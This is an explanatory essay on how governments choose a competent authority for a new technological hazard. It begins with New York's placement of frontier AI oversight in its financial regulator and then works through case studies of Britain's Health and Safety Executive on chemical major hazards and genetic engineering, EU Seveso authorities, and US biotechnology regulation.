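# Choosing Which Public Body Oversees a New Technological Hazard

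## What a government decides when it names an authority

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* gives oversight of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, to the state's financial regulator, the Department of Financial Services. An office inside the department will carry out the law. According to *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026), the office's first full-time employee is a technology lawyer who used to run compliance for an AI security company.

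Lawyers, especially in Europe, use the term "competent authority" for the public body that a law names to carry out its duties of oversight. "Competent" here means legally empowered, not skilled, so an authority may be competent from the day a statute takes effect and still employ nobody who understands the danger. European laws often leave the choice of authority to each member state. The 1996 directive on major accidents with dangerous substances, for example, required member states to set up or appoint an authority and, if necessary, to add bodies to assist it on technical matters.

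The clause that names the authority is usually short, but it settles jurisdiction, meaning which firms and activities officials can reach. A legislature set an existing body's jurisdiction for some older purpose, so an inspectorate that protects workers may have no say over a product that injures customers. The clause also settles whether officials can demand documents, enter premises, halt an activity, or fine and prosecute. The new duty may come with its own money, from taxes or from fees on the firms, or officials may have to take the money from their other work. Staffing depends on the body's pay scale and the professions it usually recruits. The clause also determines which officials the firms meet first. An engineer from a safety inspectorate will probably ask to see equipment and operating procedures, while a bank supervisor is more likely to ask who signed the risk assessment.

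These choices tend to last. Freeman and Rossi (2012), in *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space*, explain why this happens when American laws divide a task among several agencies, but most of their reasons also apply to a single agency. Congressional committees are reluctant to give up programmes they oversee, agencies fight for their authority and budgets, and an agency's beneficiaries lobby for its survival.

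### Three kinds of knowledge

Oversight of a dangerous technology draws on three kinds of knowledge. Sector expertise is knowledge of an industry's firms, equipment and working practices. Hazard expertise is technical knowledge of how the danger arises and how to measure and reduce it. Regulatory skill is the ability to write rules, inspect, investigate and enforce, whatever the subject.

In an old industry, sector expertise, hazard expertise and regulatory skill have had time to come together. An aviation inspector may have maintained aircraft, know why they crash, and have the authority to ground one. With a new hazard, they are usually spread across different organizations. The firms and the ministry that has licensed or promoted them have the sector expertise. Hazard expertise may be in university laboratories, a security agency, or the firms that create the danger. Regulatory skill belongs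 to inspectorates whose staff have never seen the technology.

Frontier AI is an extreme case. In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) assume that the risks are poorly understood and change quickly, that developers are best placed to invent safety practices but have incentives that differ from the public interest, and that regulators have limited expertise and access to information. They also assume that regulators are better at judging whether a company's practices are adequate than at writing detailed rules. They therefore conclude that governments should begin mainly with broad principles (such as "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure"), have regulators and third parties closely monitor compliance, and move towards specific rules as knowledge improves.

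If the assumption about judging practices is right, regulatory skill can replace some of the missing hazard expertise, since an official can find flaws in a safety argument without being able to write a better one. That seems true up to a point, but someone involved must be able to tell a rigorous test of a model from a weak one, and general training in inspection will not teach that. Schuett and colleagues want governments to build up regulatory capacity urgently, and they accept that a reader who rejects their assumptions might prefer more rules from the start.

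### Why oversight goes wrong

The most obvious difficulty is that a firm knows more about its own plant or product than the regulator does. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) proposes to narrow this gap with registration, reporting duties, monitoring and protection for whistleblowers. It also points out that dangerous capabilities can appear in a model unexpectedly and go undetected. The developer cannot report a capability it doesn't know about, so somebody must do the research to find it. This is partly why the paper also calls for outside experts to examine models.

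A regulator that depends on an industry for information, and perhaps for recruits, may come to serve that industry instead of the public, a problem known as capture. Capture is easier to allege than to prove. Baxter examined the supervision of large banks, where regulators and banks are in very close contact, in the *Wake Forest Law Review* and concluded that what happens there is much more complicated than capture.

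Mission conflict is a clash between two duties of one body. It can arise without any lobbying, because the legislature has often written both duties into the law. American law charges the Federal Aviation Administration with encouraging civil aviation and with keeping it safe. The Food and Drug Administration must review new medicines promptly but also take the time to make sure that they are safe and effective. Carrigan's *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* (2018) gives statistical support to the worry that such conflicts harm performance, finding that American federal agencies with more programmes perform worse.

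Biber (2009), in *Too Many Things to Do*, explains how an agency can neglect one of its duties without capture or bad faith. He starts from a standard economic model in which a principal (here Congress) delegates work to an agent (here a federal agency) and cannot see everything the agent does. Suppose the agent has four tasks, A to D, and is rewarded for how well it appears to do each. Its effort on task A then depends on two things.

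Suppose Congress gives an agency four duties, A, B, C and D. How much effort A gets depends partly on whether it helps or hinders the rest. Economists call tasks complements if more work on one makes the others easier, and substitutes if it makes them harder. The agency has good reason to put off a substitute, because time spent on it reduces success elsewhere. Effort also depends on measurement. If Congress can measure B, C and D accurately but A only with large errors, extra work on A may never show up in the agency's measured performance, so the agency does better to work on the others. A duty that conflicts with the others and is hard to measure will therefore get too little effort. Biber stresses that this happens even if the agency wants exactly what Congress wants, as long as Congress cannot be certain of this and so has to reward what it can observe.

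His main example is the United States Forest Service. For decades the Service set aside areas where it barred commercial logging and intense development. As timber became more valuable, there was evidence that the Service was increasingly reopening these areas. Timber is easier to measure than the value of wilderness. In 1964 Congress passed the Wilderness Act, which took the power to create or abolish wilderness areas from the land agencies and reserved it for Congress.

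The theory predicts the direction of the bias but not its size. Economists developed it for private firms, where pay can follow results closely, and Biber grants that Congress's rewards and penalties (hearings, budgets, a wider or narrower jurisdiction) are much cruder. Safety still looks badly exposed to the bias, because prevented accidents are much harder to count than the licences an agency issued last year. When a legislature assigns a new hazard to an existing body, the hazard also tends to become a secondary duty, with no agreed measure of success and a staff already busy with other work. How bad this is depends on whether the old and new duties are substitutes or complements. For example, officials responsible for a reliable electricity supply already have reasons to worry about a cyber attack that could cause a blackout.

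### The four options

A government can assign a new hazard to a general-purpose regulator, which oversees one kind of harm, such as injury at work, across many industries. The best argument for this is that regulatory skill takes years to build, and such a regulator already has trained inspectors, tested procedures and a record in court. It also oversees too many industries to depend on any one of them. Critics reply that it understands neither the technology nor the danger, so it may allow what it should stop, or the reverse.

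Defenders answer that such a body can acquire the knowledge. It can require the operator to submit a safety case, a documented argument that an activity is acceptably safe, and examine it. It can also hire specialists, and Biber describes a large example of this. Since 1970 the National Environmental Policy Act has required every American federal agency to write a detailed statement of environmental effects before any major action that would significantly affect the environment. By 2002 agencies were producing about 500 such statements and 50,000 shorter assessments a year. To do the work, bodies such as the Army Corps of Engineers, long an organisation of engineers, hired biologists and other environmental specialists. Biber thinks these recruits may have changed their agencies more than the paperwork did. So an old body can absorb a new profession if the law gives it a steady supply of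 work that only that profession can do. The answer is less convincing where specialists are few and the regulated firms can outbid the government for them.

A sector regulator oversees one industry, such as energy or finance, for many kinds of harm. Its officials know the firms, understand the equipment, and can weigh a new requirement against existing ones. The main objection is that this closeness makes regulatory capture more likely, and that sector bodies often have a duty to help the industry grow. The usual remedy is to remove that duty. Congress did this in 1974 when it split the Atomic Energy Commission, moving safety to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and research and development to what became the Department of Energy. In 2002 it divided the Immigration and Naturalization Service, which had both served immigrants and enforced the law against them, into three bodies.

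Biber doubts that splitting an agency can do much in general, because many duties are too entangled to separate. He argues that it would be silly to put logging, mining, grazing and recreation on the same piece of land under separate agencies. They would have to coordinate constantly, and any new body that coordinated them would face the original conflict. Some technologies also don't fit within any one sector. Anderljung and colleagues note that customers can build a frontier model into products in many fields, some of them safety-critical, so each field's regulator would see only its own portion of the risk.

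The third course is to create a dedicated authority for the one hazard or technology. Biber's theory supports the reformers here. A duty that would come last in an older body becomes the new body's whole purpose, so it can recruit and train people for that duty and perhaps develop expertise that no one could have built elsewhere. A clear mission also helps to motivate staff whom the government cannot pay very well. But a new body costs money, upsets the existing balance among agencies, and begins with no inspectors or habits of enforcement while the technology keeps developing. Because it oversees only one industry, it may also grow close to that industry. Advocates can reply that a new body may inherit experience, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission did when it took over safety work that its predecessor had been doing for years, but this applies only if somebody was already doing the work.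 A new body also still has some competing duties, since it must comply with laws on such things as freedom of information.

Finally, a government can leave power with an existing authority and pair it with a technical adviser, a body that supplies hazard expertise but has no power over firms. European law on trade in endangered wildlife similarly requires each member state to designate a management authority and one or more separate scientific authorities. This arrangement is quick to set up because nobody has to move the scientists into an inspectorate or teach them to prosecute. The risk is that neither body takes responsibility, since the adviser cannot compel a firm to show it anything, and the authority can ignore the advice or use it to deflect blame.

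An advisory body's influence depends largely on how the law ties officials to its advice, and Freeman and Rossi distinguish several degrees. A law can allow officials to consult another body or require them to. It can also require them to respond publicly to the advice, or to follow it by default and justify any departure. The strictest laws bar officials from acting without the other body's agreement. Biber similarly distinguishes the "agency as lobbyist", which can only try to persuade another agency, from the "agency as regulator", which can block its decision. Binding advice better protects a neglected duty, but it also brings delay and litigation, and a veto gives the adviser a share of the decision.

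### When several bodies share the task

In practice legislatures often name more than one authority. *When we walk in the White House, we're joined at the hip* cites a count by Farhang and Yaver (2016) in which the average American law delegates power to almost three executive agencies. Freeman and Rossi dislike the common word for this, "redundancy", because it suggests that the agencies merely duplicate one another. They prefer "shared regulatory space" and sort it into four types:

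- Overlapping functions, where two agencies do essentially the same job. The Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission both enforce competition law.
- Related assignments, where each agency has its own part of a larger scheme. Fifteen federal agencies play a part in American food safety; the Department of Agriculture covers meat, for instance, and the Food and Drug Administration most other foods.
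- Interacting assignments, where agencies with different missions must cooperate on some task, as law enforcement officers and the managers of public land do along the border.
- Concurrence, where an activity needs the approval of every agency involved, so that any one of them can stop it. A power line across federal land may need several such approvals.

When agencies share authority, they spend time on boundary disputes, firms face inconsistent rules, and a risk can go unaddressed because no agency is responsible for it. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal bodies for Congress, reviewed food safety in 2008 and found inconsistent oversight, poor coordination and wasted resources. But a second agency can act if the first fails, and it brings different expertise. An industry that wants to capture its regulators must also lobby more of them. Freeman and Rossi favour better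 coordination over mergers, partly because Congress rarely merges agencies or reassigns their functions.

Freeman and Rossi also show why a legislature might divide a task for reasons that have little to do with who knows most. They apply a bargaining model by McCubbins, Noll and Weingast to vehicle emissions. The model represents each policy as a point on a plane, with one axis for the strictness of environmental protection and the other for the protection of established firms. The President, the House and the Senate each have a preferred point, and each will accept a new policy only if it is closer to that point than the status quo is. The policies each will accept therefore lie inside a circle that is centered on its preferred point and passes through the status quo. All three can agree only on a policy that lies where the circles overlap.

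If lawmakers gave the matter to the Environmental Protection Agency alone, it would choose a policy too strict to fall inside their area of agreement. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which regulates vehicles, would choose one too lenient. If the two agencies must decide together, however, they will settle somewhere between their separate positions, and part of that range falls inside the area of agreement. So lawmakers who could never agree on either agency alone may agree on both, particularly if a new agency would be expensive. Freeman and Rossi add that the agencies may still choose a policy the lawmakers dislike. But the model gives us a reason not to assume that a government picked an authority because it was the best qualified.

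### Five questions for any designation

Designations as different as those for a chemical plant and an AI model become comparable if one puts the same five questions to each.

1. Whom did the government choose, and over which other candidates? The reasons that ministers or legislators gave at the time matter here, and so does any sign of a bargain.
2. What did the chosen body know at the start? The answer has to cover sector expertise, hazard expertise and regulatory skill separately, because a body can be strong in one and have almost nothing of the others.
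3. How did it obtain the rest? It may have hired specialists, taken over another body's staff, relied on an adviser, or made the firms supply the knowledge through reports and safety cases.
4. What did it do in its first years? Inspections, rules, refusals and penalties are better evidence than strategy documents. If the hazard was one duty among many, the number of people who worked on it full-time is a fair test of Biber's prediction.
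5. What did the government later change? This needs some care. Ministers may reorganise a sound regulator after a disaster because they have to be seen to act, and a poor arrangement can survive for decades because committees, officials and firms have all grown used to it.

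## Chemical plants and genetic engineering under Britain's general safety regulator

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) is a general-purpose regulator. It began work in January 1975 with inspectors from several older bodies. Over the next ten years, it became responsible for two hazards that few of those inspectors understood, very large chemical explosions and genetic engineering. It later took on offshore oil rigs and tall buildings.

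### Why Robens wanted one inspectorate

In May 1970 the Employment Secretary, Barbara Castle, appointed a committee under Lord Robens, the chairman of the National Coal Board, to review safety at work. Accidents at work were killing about 1,000 people a year and injuring half a million. Payne (2018), in *Questions on Notice from EESBC's public hearing*, reproduces the committee's 1972 report for an Australian parliamentary inquiry. The committee found nine groups of safety statutes, which five government departments administered through seven central inspectorates. The statutes left some five million workers uncovered.

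Its main complaint was that this arrangement scattered scarce experts. Dust endangered people in coal mines, cotton mills, asbestos factories and atomic energy plants. Much the same specialists could have advised on all these workplaces, but each inspectorate kept its own. The Explosives Inspectorate had nine inspectors, all in London, and the inspectorate that dealt with fumes from chemical works had 36.

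Divided responsibility also blocked new rules. The Home Office administered the law on explosives and petroleum, while the Department of Employment administered the Factories Act. Neither could regulate flammable substances comprehensively without intruding on the other's responsibilities, and a committee of officials had been reviewing the problem since 1968. Home Office inspectors watched small explosives factories closely, but a huge petroleum depot might get its licence from a local council too small to employ an expert. Officials did not always know what was on a site, because a factory could, with very few exceptions, introduce a new process or substance without notifying the Factory Inspectorate.

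The mining and farming inspectorates had the best case for staying separate. Their defenders said that each industry had its own dangers and needed inspectors who knew it intimately, and that most countries administered mine safety separately. The Robens committee replied that the Factories Act already covered chemicals, construction, shipbuilding and docks, with special rules for each. Others argued that safety belonged with the ministry that handled the government's other dealings with an industry. The committee found this unconvincing because the mines and farm inspectors seemed rather isolated from their parent departments. Their isolation casts doubt on the usual argument for a sector regulator, which assumes that safety inspectors learn from the ministry they work in.

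The Robens committee wanted a safety body with general powers and management, but it proposed that every inspector should be a specialist of some kind. Factory inspectors had to be ready to move to any district, enter any factory and speak with authority, which the committee thought was too much to expect of anyone. Most were graduates, but fewer than 60% had studied a scientific or technical subject. Employers told the committee that they wanted to discuss safety with someone who knew their industry. Under the committee's proposals, a special unit would deal with hazards that could injure the public on a large scale, starting with staff from the Explosives Inspectorate and the chemical branch of the Factory Inspectorate. Standing committees of outside experts would advise on explosive and toxic substances.

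The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 put most of this plan into law. Robens wanted a single authority, but the Act created two bodies. A Health and Safety Commission, with three seats each for nominees of employers and trade unions, made policy and proposed regulations, and HSE employed the inspectors. Myers (2022), in *Reflections on Robens*, a history by former HSE staff, gives two reasons for the split: it protected inspectors from the interests represented on the Commission, and it kept them in the civil service, where the law could give them more discretion. The Act barred the Commission from individual enforcement decisions, so industry could help write the rules but had no vote on whether to prosecute a firm. The government merged the two bodies in 2008.

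Bringing the inspectorates together was easier than unifying the law. Myers recalls that the mining industry resisted new regulations until shortly before it had almost disappeared.

### Flixborough and the committee of experts

On 1 June 1974, while the bill was still before Parliament, an explosion destroyed a chemical works at Flixborough in Lincolnshire. A badly designed modification to the plant had failed and released tonnes of hot cyclohexane, a flammable liquid, which formed a cloud and ignited. The explosion killed 28 people and damaged 1,821 houses, shops and factories, according to *Major Hazards* (Williams, 1992), an account by an HSE official. The Chief Inspector of Factories had publicly warned of the possibility of such accidents in his annual report for 1967.

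The firm lacked knowledge too. The official inquiry found that the works engineer's post was vacant and that nobody on site was trained to design the bypass pipe that failed. This mattered later because the new system would rely on firms to explain their own dangers.

The Employment Secretary, Michael Foot, announced a committee of experts within the month. He also set up a major hazards unit in his own department without waiting for the new Act (Hansard, the official record of Parliament, 27 June 1974). The committee became the Advisory Committee on Major Hazards. Its terms of reference were to identify the types of installation, other than nuclear ones, that could seriously endanger workers, the public or the environment, and to advise on controlling them (Hansard, 4 November 1974).

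The committee gave general advice and did not examine individual sites. A minister told Parliament this on 10 April 1975, when a member asked how many sites it was considering (Hansard). He added that he had no precise information on the number of large stores of liquefied petroleum gas. Nearly a year after Flixborough, the new regulator therefore had legal power over dangerous sites but no full list of them.

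The committee reported in 1976, 1979 and 1984. Its first report set out the strategy that Britain has broadly followed since. Officials should first identify the dangerous sites. Operators should then assess what could go wrong and take precautions. Because some risk would remain, planners should keep homes away from the most dangerous sites, and everyone should prepare for an emergency. The committee defined dangerous sites by naming chemicals and setting a threshold quantity for each, above which an accident might do serious harm outside the site.

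HSE still needed people who could assess individual plants. On 5 November 1974 a minister said he hoped to enlarge the unified inspectorate by about half over the next few years (Hansard). In 1979 HSE formed a Major Hazards Assessment Unit with staff from several disciplines. Barrell, a member of the unit, described its work in December 1984 in *Developments in the Control of Major Hazards*. The unit also paid the safety directorate of the UK Atomic Energy Authority about £730,000 a year for 17 person-years of work. So HSE got part of its hazard expertise from the nuclear industry, which had been estimating the chances of rare accidents for longer than chemical firms had.

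Both devices later became standard advice. The International Labour Organization published a code of practice on major accidents in 1991. Its chapter *General duties*, which the legal site vLex reproduces, says that an authority without the necessary expertise should get it from industry or outside consultants, who must keep what they learn confidential. A later chapter, *Implementation of a major hazard control system*, advises countries starting from nothing to consider a group of experts.

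### How firms came to supply the missing knowledge

HSE published draft regulations on notification and hazard surveys in 1978, and Barrell's *Assessment of Chemical Plant for the Proposed Hazardous Installations* discussed how to apply them. The government meant to introduce the two duties in turn, but introduced only notification as planned. The European Commission had decided to propose a directive after several accidents on the continent. The most notorious was at Seveso in Italy in 1976, where a runaway reaction at a pesticide plant contaminated almost 2,000 hectares with dioxin and other poisons and led to the deaths of more than 70,000 animals. The Seveso Directive followed in 1982. Britain dropped its survey rules and implemented the directive through the Control of Industrial Major Accident Hazards Regulations. Hansard for 18 December 1984 records that ministers laid these regulations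 before Parliament that month.

The complete system worked as follows:

1. The regulations listed dangerous substances and a threshold quantity for each. An operator could compare its own stock with the list, so officials did not need to know in advance which sites were dangerous.
2. Under regulations of 1982, an operator above a threshold had to tell HSE where its site was and give certain details of its operations. By December 1984 HSE knew of about 1,750 sites. It passed their details to local authorities and the emergency services.
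3. Under the 1984 regulations, operators of the most hazardous sites also had to write a safety report. This described the substances, the plant and its management. The operator had to work out which major accidents could happen and show how it would prevent them or limit the harm.
4. HSE evaluated the report. Inspectors could then compare the plant with the firm's own description of it, and under the 1974 Act they could order a firm to improve its precautions or to stop dangerous work.
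5. The operator wrote an emergency plan for the site, gave the county's emergency planners the technical information they needed for a plan outside it, and told people nearby what to do in an accident.

A new site had to submit its report at least three months before it opened, while existing sites had until January 1989. Operators had to update their reports every three years, or sooner if circumstances changed. Barrell expected reports from about 250 sites with large quantities of dangerous materials, and from about 1,000 with smaller quantities of very toxic, flammable or explosive materials.

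A safety report is useful partly because the operator has to write it. At Flixborough, a firm had altered its plant without anyone competent asking what would happen if the alteration failed. An operator that must list its possible accidents for a regulator has to find someone competent to identify them, so the firm learns about its own hazards as well as informing the regulator.

But HSE needed considerable expertise to assess the reports it received. Williams recalls that they caused more concern and difficulty at first than any other part of the regulations. Firms and officials argued over how much detail to include, whether to estimate risks in numbers, and whether firms would have to fit new safety devices to old plant. Each report also took HSE a lot of time, and Barrell openly asked whether the 1,000 reports from smaller stores were a good use of scarce staff. HSE had internal guidelines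 for assessors but no specific criteria for accepting or rejecting a report until it drew up detailed ones for the 1999 regulations, so for about fifteen years a good deal depended on the individual assessor's judgement.

The thresholds were also somewhat arbitrary. As Barrell pointed out, 26 tonnes of butane is hardly more dangerous than 24 tonnes in the same kind of tank. Williams adds that the negotiators of the Seveso Directive deliberately narrowed it to save resources, and that a site outside it could still have an accident that harmed its neighbours. Firms also lacked some of the data they needed for their reports. In 1984, data on equipment failure rates were still scarce and unreliable, and data on human error were worse.

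Local planners began consulting HSE in significant numbers in 1976 about building near dangerous sites. HSE first recommended a uniform safety zone, with very cautious distances. It then based the distances on how far a fire or toxic cloud might reach, and later began to include the likelihood of an accident. Some critics called HSE a major cause of land blight, and others accused it of frightening residents. Barrell described the experience as "a very public learning curve". This suggests that even an established regulator with a specialist unit and a research budget needed most of a decade to settle its view of a new hazard.

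The 1984 regulations also covered damage to the environment, which was unusual for HSE. Robens had wanted the inspectors of chemical fumes inside the new authority, because he thought it made little sense to divide control of a single hazard that threatened people both inside and outside a factory. They joined HSE, but the government moved them out in 1987, and their work later passed to the Environment Agency. When Britain implemented the second Seveso Directive in 1999, it therefore made HSE and the environment agencies a joint competent authority. An operator sends them one safety report, and HSE tells its assessors to judge only the risks to people and leave environmental risks to the agencies. *The Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015* (2015) replaced the 1999 rules and kept the joint arrangement, with the nuclear regulator taking HSE's place at nuclear sites.

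### Genetic engineering: advice first, legal power second

In 1974 a group of American biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues to postpone certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. They feared that the altered bacteria might spread disease. No accident had happened, hardly any industry existed, and the people who best understood the danger were those who wanted to do the experiments.

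In 1976 a British government working party recommended that laboratories submit their plans to a central body. Later that year the government created the Genetic Manipulation Advisory Group, under the Department of Education and Science. Its members included scientists and representatives of employers, trade unions and the public. The group reviewed each proposal and advised on the level of containment, from ordinary good laboratory practice with a few additions to sealed rooms like those used for the most dangerous viruses.

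The advisory group had no legal power over laboratories. Universities had good reason to cooperate because the research councils that funded their work expected it, but the group had no such leverage over private companies. The Health and Safety (Genetic Manipulation) Regulations 1978, made under the 1974 Act, required anyone planning genetic manipulation, including private companies, to notify both HSE and the advisory group beforehand.

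The regulations required laboratories to give notice of their work but not to get permission for it. The advisory group judged the science, while HSE's inspectors could enter the laboratory, issue notices and prosecute. The group was near the weak end of Freeman and Rossi's scale for advisory bodies, with a right to hear about the work but no veto. Its advice probably carried more weight in practice, because a laboratory that rejected it would have had difficulty persuading an inspector or a court that it had taken all reasonable precautions.

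The arrangement resembled one that the Robens committee had suggested for toxic chemicals. The chemical industry had told Robens that only about 30 new substances a year went on to industrial use. He proposed that manufacturers notify the new authority of each one, and that an expert committee investigate only the few that looked suspicious.

At first the advisory group set containment largely by the source of the DNA, and treated DNA from species closer to humans as more dangerous. Around 1979 it adopted a calculation with three factors. Access was the chance that the altered organism, or its DNA, would reach vulnerable cells in the human body. Expression was the chance that the inserted gene would make its product there, and damage was the chance that the product would cause harm. Assessors multiplied the three:

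risk = access × expression × damage

Suppose a bacterium has a one in a million chance of reaching such cells, and expression and damage each have a one in a thousand chance. The product is one in a million million, so the work needs only light containment. If a scientist uses a weakened strain that cannot survive in the gut, the chance of access falls, and the required containment may fall too. The figures were rough guesses, and multiplying them can make the result look more precise than it is. But a laboratory could use the method to see which assumption its case depended on and to do much of the assessment itself, as a chemical firm could with its safety report.

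In 1984 the government replaced the group with an Advisory Committee on Genetic Manipulation, which advised the Health and Safety Commission and HSE. By then scientists were less worried about the experiments, and companies were starting to use the technique for production. The move brought the advisers closer to the people who could enforce their advice, but it also made them look less independent of the regulator. This mattered less than it would have in 1976, when the public was more afraid.

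Under Britain's current rules, the Genetically Modified Organisms (Contained Use) Regulations 2014, a laboratory assesses its own project with advice from a safety committee, and notifies the authorities before first using its premises for such work. The regulations sort work with microorganisms into four classes, and projects in the two most dangerous classes need consent as well as notification. HSE and environment ministers act jointly as the competent authority, and HSE carries out the inspections. Outside scientists advise on difficult cases. Environment ministers decide on releases into fields, with advice from a different expert committee. The United States instead divided oversight among existing agencies by product.

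HSE used experts differently for the two hazards. The major hazards committee advised on policy and left individual plants to HSE's engineers. The genetic manipulation group had to judge individual experiments, because few of HSE's factory and mine inspectors could. No epidemic came from a British genetic engineering laboratory in those years, but this is weak evidence that the arrangement worked, because the danger turned out to be much smaller than many scientists had feared.

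### How other European states divided the same duties

The Seveso Directive gives a rare chance to compare governments' choices of authority, because it has given many of them the same duties. The current version, the European Union's *Directive 2012/18/EU* (2012), lets a state name one authority, or several if they fully coordinate their procedures.

In 2017 the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service, asked governments which authorities they had chosen to carry out Seveso responsibilities. *Division of Seveso responsibilities in EU/EEA Competent Authorities* (Kuusik, 2021) summarises replies from 19 countries. The table gives the number of countries with each type of authority at each level of government.

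| Type of authority | National | Regional | Local |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Environment | 12 | 10 | 7 |
| Civil protection or fire service | 13 | 15 | 13 |
| Labour | 9 | 4 | 0 |
| Other | 11 | 3 | 9 |

Only Hungary and Spain relied on a single authority. Civil protection bodies or fire services had a part in every country except Austria, and environmental bodies in all but five. Labour authorities, the group to which HSE belongs, had a part in ten countries but seldom led. Each country also names a focal point, its main contact for the directive. Nine countries had an environmental body in this role, eight a civil protection body and three a labour body, with some naming more than one.

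These differences probably reflect which bodies each government already had. A fire service knows how to respond to an explosion, an environmental inspector knows how a spill reaches a river, and a labour inspector has often been inside the factory before. The directive covers all three areas, so most governments combined several bodies.

The European Commission's report on how the system performed from 2015 to 2018 covered 11,776 sites in 28 countries, including Britain. Its *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025) covers 2019 to 2022 and lists 11,059 sites in 27 countries in 2022, after Britain had left. Authorities inspected 65% of the more hazardous sites at least once a year, down from 69% in the earlier period, and set the frequency for the rest by systematically assessing their hazards. Nine countries banned operations at a total of 67 sites because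 of serious deficiencies. About 96% of the more hazardous sites had an external emergency plan or an exemption, but authorities had not tested 21% of the plans in the previous three years, which many blamed on the pandemic.

None of this shows that one kind of authority works better than another. The Commission breaks its figures down by country, not by type of authority, but combining them with Kuusik's list allows a rough comparison. In 2022 the eight EU countries on the list with a labour authority reported giving safety information to the public near at least 95% of their more hazardous sites. Of the nine without one, eight reported at least 99%, and Spain reported 81%. Spain was also one of the two countries with a single authority, but the other, Hungary, reported 100%. The comparison shows no pattern, and it relies on governments' reports about themselves.

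Enforcement figures are no better as a guide. Authorities recorded 8,207 coercive measures in 2015 to 2018, but the Netherlands and Romania accounted for 93% of them. Those two countries were probably counting different things from the others, since their chemical plants are unlikely to have been so much worse. The Commission's inspection figures are also inconsistent. In its later report, it said the share of less hazardous sites inspected at least every three years had risen from 65% to 86%. But its earlier report had put the share at 92% (6,140 of 6,686), which would mean it fell.

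Accidents would be the best measure of whether a country's choice of authority makes any difference, but there are too few to tell. Governments reported 62 major accidents from 2019 to 2022, or about one a year for every 700 sites, so a country with 200 sites would expect one roughly every three and a half years. Reporting is also incomplete. Williams described large-scale under-reporting in the directive's first decade, and the Commission warned that its figures for 2016 to 2018 were probably missing some accidents.

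Opinion surveys give some support to the system as a whole. *F-SEVESO Study of the effectiveness of the Seveso II Directive* (Salvi, Jovanovic and colleagues, 2008) drew on 156 questionnaires, 102 from industry and 33 from authorities, and 23 interviews. All groups thought that sites under the directive had become noticeably safer than other sites. Most respondents said that its application varied between countries and even within them, and many recommended better coordination among the authorities in each country. Coordination may well matter more than which ministry an inspector works for, but the Joint Research Centre's survey did not cover how the authorities in a country work together.

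## Genetically engineered organisms divided among American agencies

Britain put HSE in charge of genetic engineering and gave it an expert committee. The United States also had a general workplace regulator, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), but OSHA saw no need for a special role. Its 1986 policy notice, *Biotechnology*, stated that existing standards and employers' general duty to keep workers safe were enough without new rules. Most of the work went to three agencies that already reviewed products: the Department of Agriculture (USDA), the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The White House set out this division in June 1986 in a policy called the Coordinated Framework, which created no new law or agency.

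### Why the White House relied on existing laws

By 1984 companies wanted to move engineered organisms from the laboratory into fields, and the White House formed a working group of officials to decide whether existing laws were adequate. The Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology* (1986) explains why the group thought they mostly were. Existing laws would protect the public sooner than new legislation and give companies more certainty. A single new law also looked impractical, because the same techniques would produce medicines, foods, crops and pesticides, which different agencies already regulated. The group regarded genetic engineering as an extension of older breeding methods, so it wanted agencies to treat similar products similarly, regardless of how companies made them.

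The group also wanted to avoid impeding "the growth of an infant industry". In a statement that month, the White House predicted that biotechnology would become a major industrial force and called the United States the world leader in it (Reagan Library, 1986).

Jurisdiction followed a product's intended use. The table simplifies the division and leaves out, for example, animal vaccines and meat, which went to USDA.

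| Agency | Older laws it relied on | Main products | What it was equipped to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| USDA | Laws on plant pests and plant quarantine | Crops and other plants | Harm to plants |
| EPA | Laws on pesticides and toxic chemicals | Microbes used as pesticides or in industry | Harm to people and the environment |
| FDA | Law on food, drugs and medical devices | Foods, medicines, drugs for animals | Safety of food; safety and effectiveness of drugs |

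Some products, such as corn engineered to make its own insecticide, need review by all three agencies. USDA decides whether the corn is safe to grow, EPA reviews the insecticide, and FDA oversees the corn as food. The framework named a lead agency where reviews overlapped, and the agencies agreed to let their scientists take part in one another's reviews. A committee of senior officials wrote common definitions. It defined a "new" organism, for example, as roughly one that combined genes from different genera.

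A White House policy could not give any agency a power that Congress had not granted. Fogleman (1987), in *Regulating Science*, noted that the 1984 draft of the framework cited no legal authority of its own. Each agency therefore had to fit engineered organisms into the wording of a statute written for something else. EPA reviewed certain microbes under a law on toxic chemicals, and FDA later treated DNA added to animals as a veterinary drug. It reviewed a fast-growing salmon on this basis and approved it in 2015, after about twenty years.

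### How a law on plant pests decided which crops USDA could regulate

USDA gave the work to its Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS), which protects farms from imported pests and diseases. APHIS staff knew crops, growers and quarantine well. The agency's main legal power was over "plant pests", organisms that can injure or cause disease in plants. Corn and soybeans are not plant pests, so in 1987 APHIS wrote a rule that covered engineered varieties based on how developers had made them.

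Under the rule, the recipient is the plant that the developer alters, the donor supplies the new gene, and the vector carries the gene into the plant. If any of these three organisms is a listed plant pest, APHIS regulates the finished plant until the developer shows that the plant is unlikely to pose a greater pest risk than the unaltered version. APHIS can also regulate an organism that it has reason to believe is a pest, or one whose parts are unclassified.

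*Milk-Protein Soybeans And Fern-Derived Insect Resistance* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Duane Morris, uses insect-resistant corn as an example. The gene comes from a soil bacterium that does not harm plants, but developers often insert it with another bacterium, *Agrobacterium tumefaciens*, which causes tumours in plants. Although they first remove its disease-causing genes, the bacterium is still on the list of plant pests, so APHIS regulates corn made this way.

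In the 1980s USDA's plant-pest rule covered nearly all engineered plants, because almost all developers used *Agrobacterium* or DNA from a plant virus. The rule's coverage depended on developers continuing to use these methods. Scotts, a lawn-care company, engineered Kentucky bluegrass to survive the herbicide glyphosate by taking genes from other plants and firing them into the cells on tiny metal particles. In July 2011 USDA confirmed that it had no power over the grass under the plant-pest rule. If Scotts had inserted the same genes with *Agrobacterium*, it would have needed authorisation even for a field trial.

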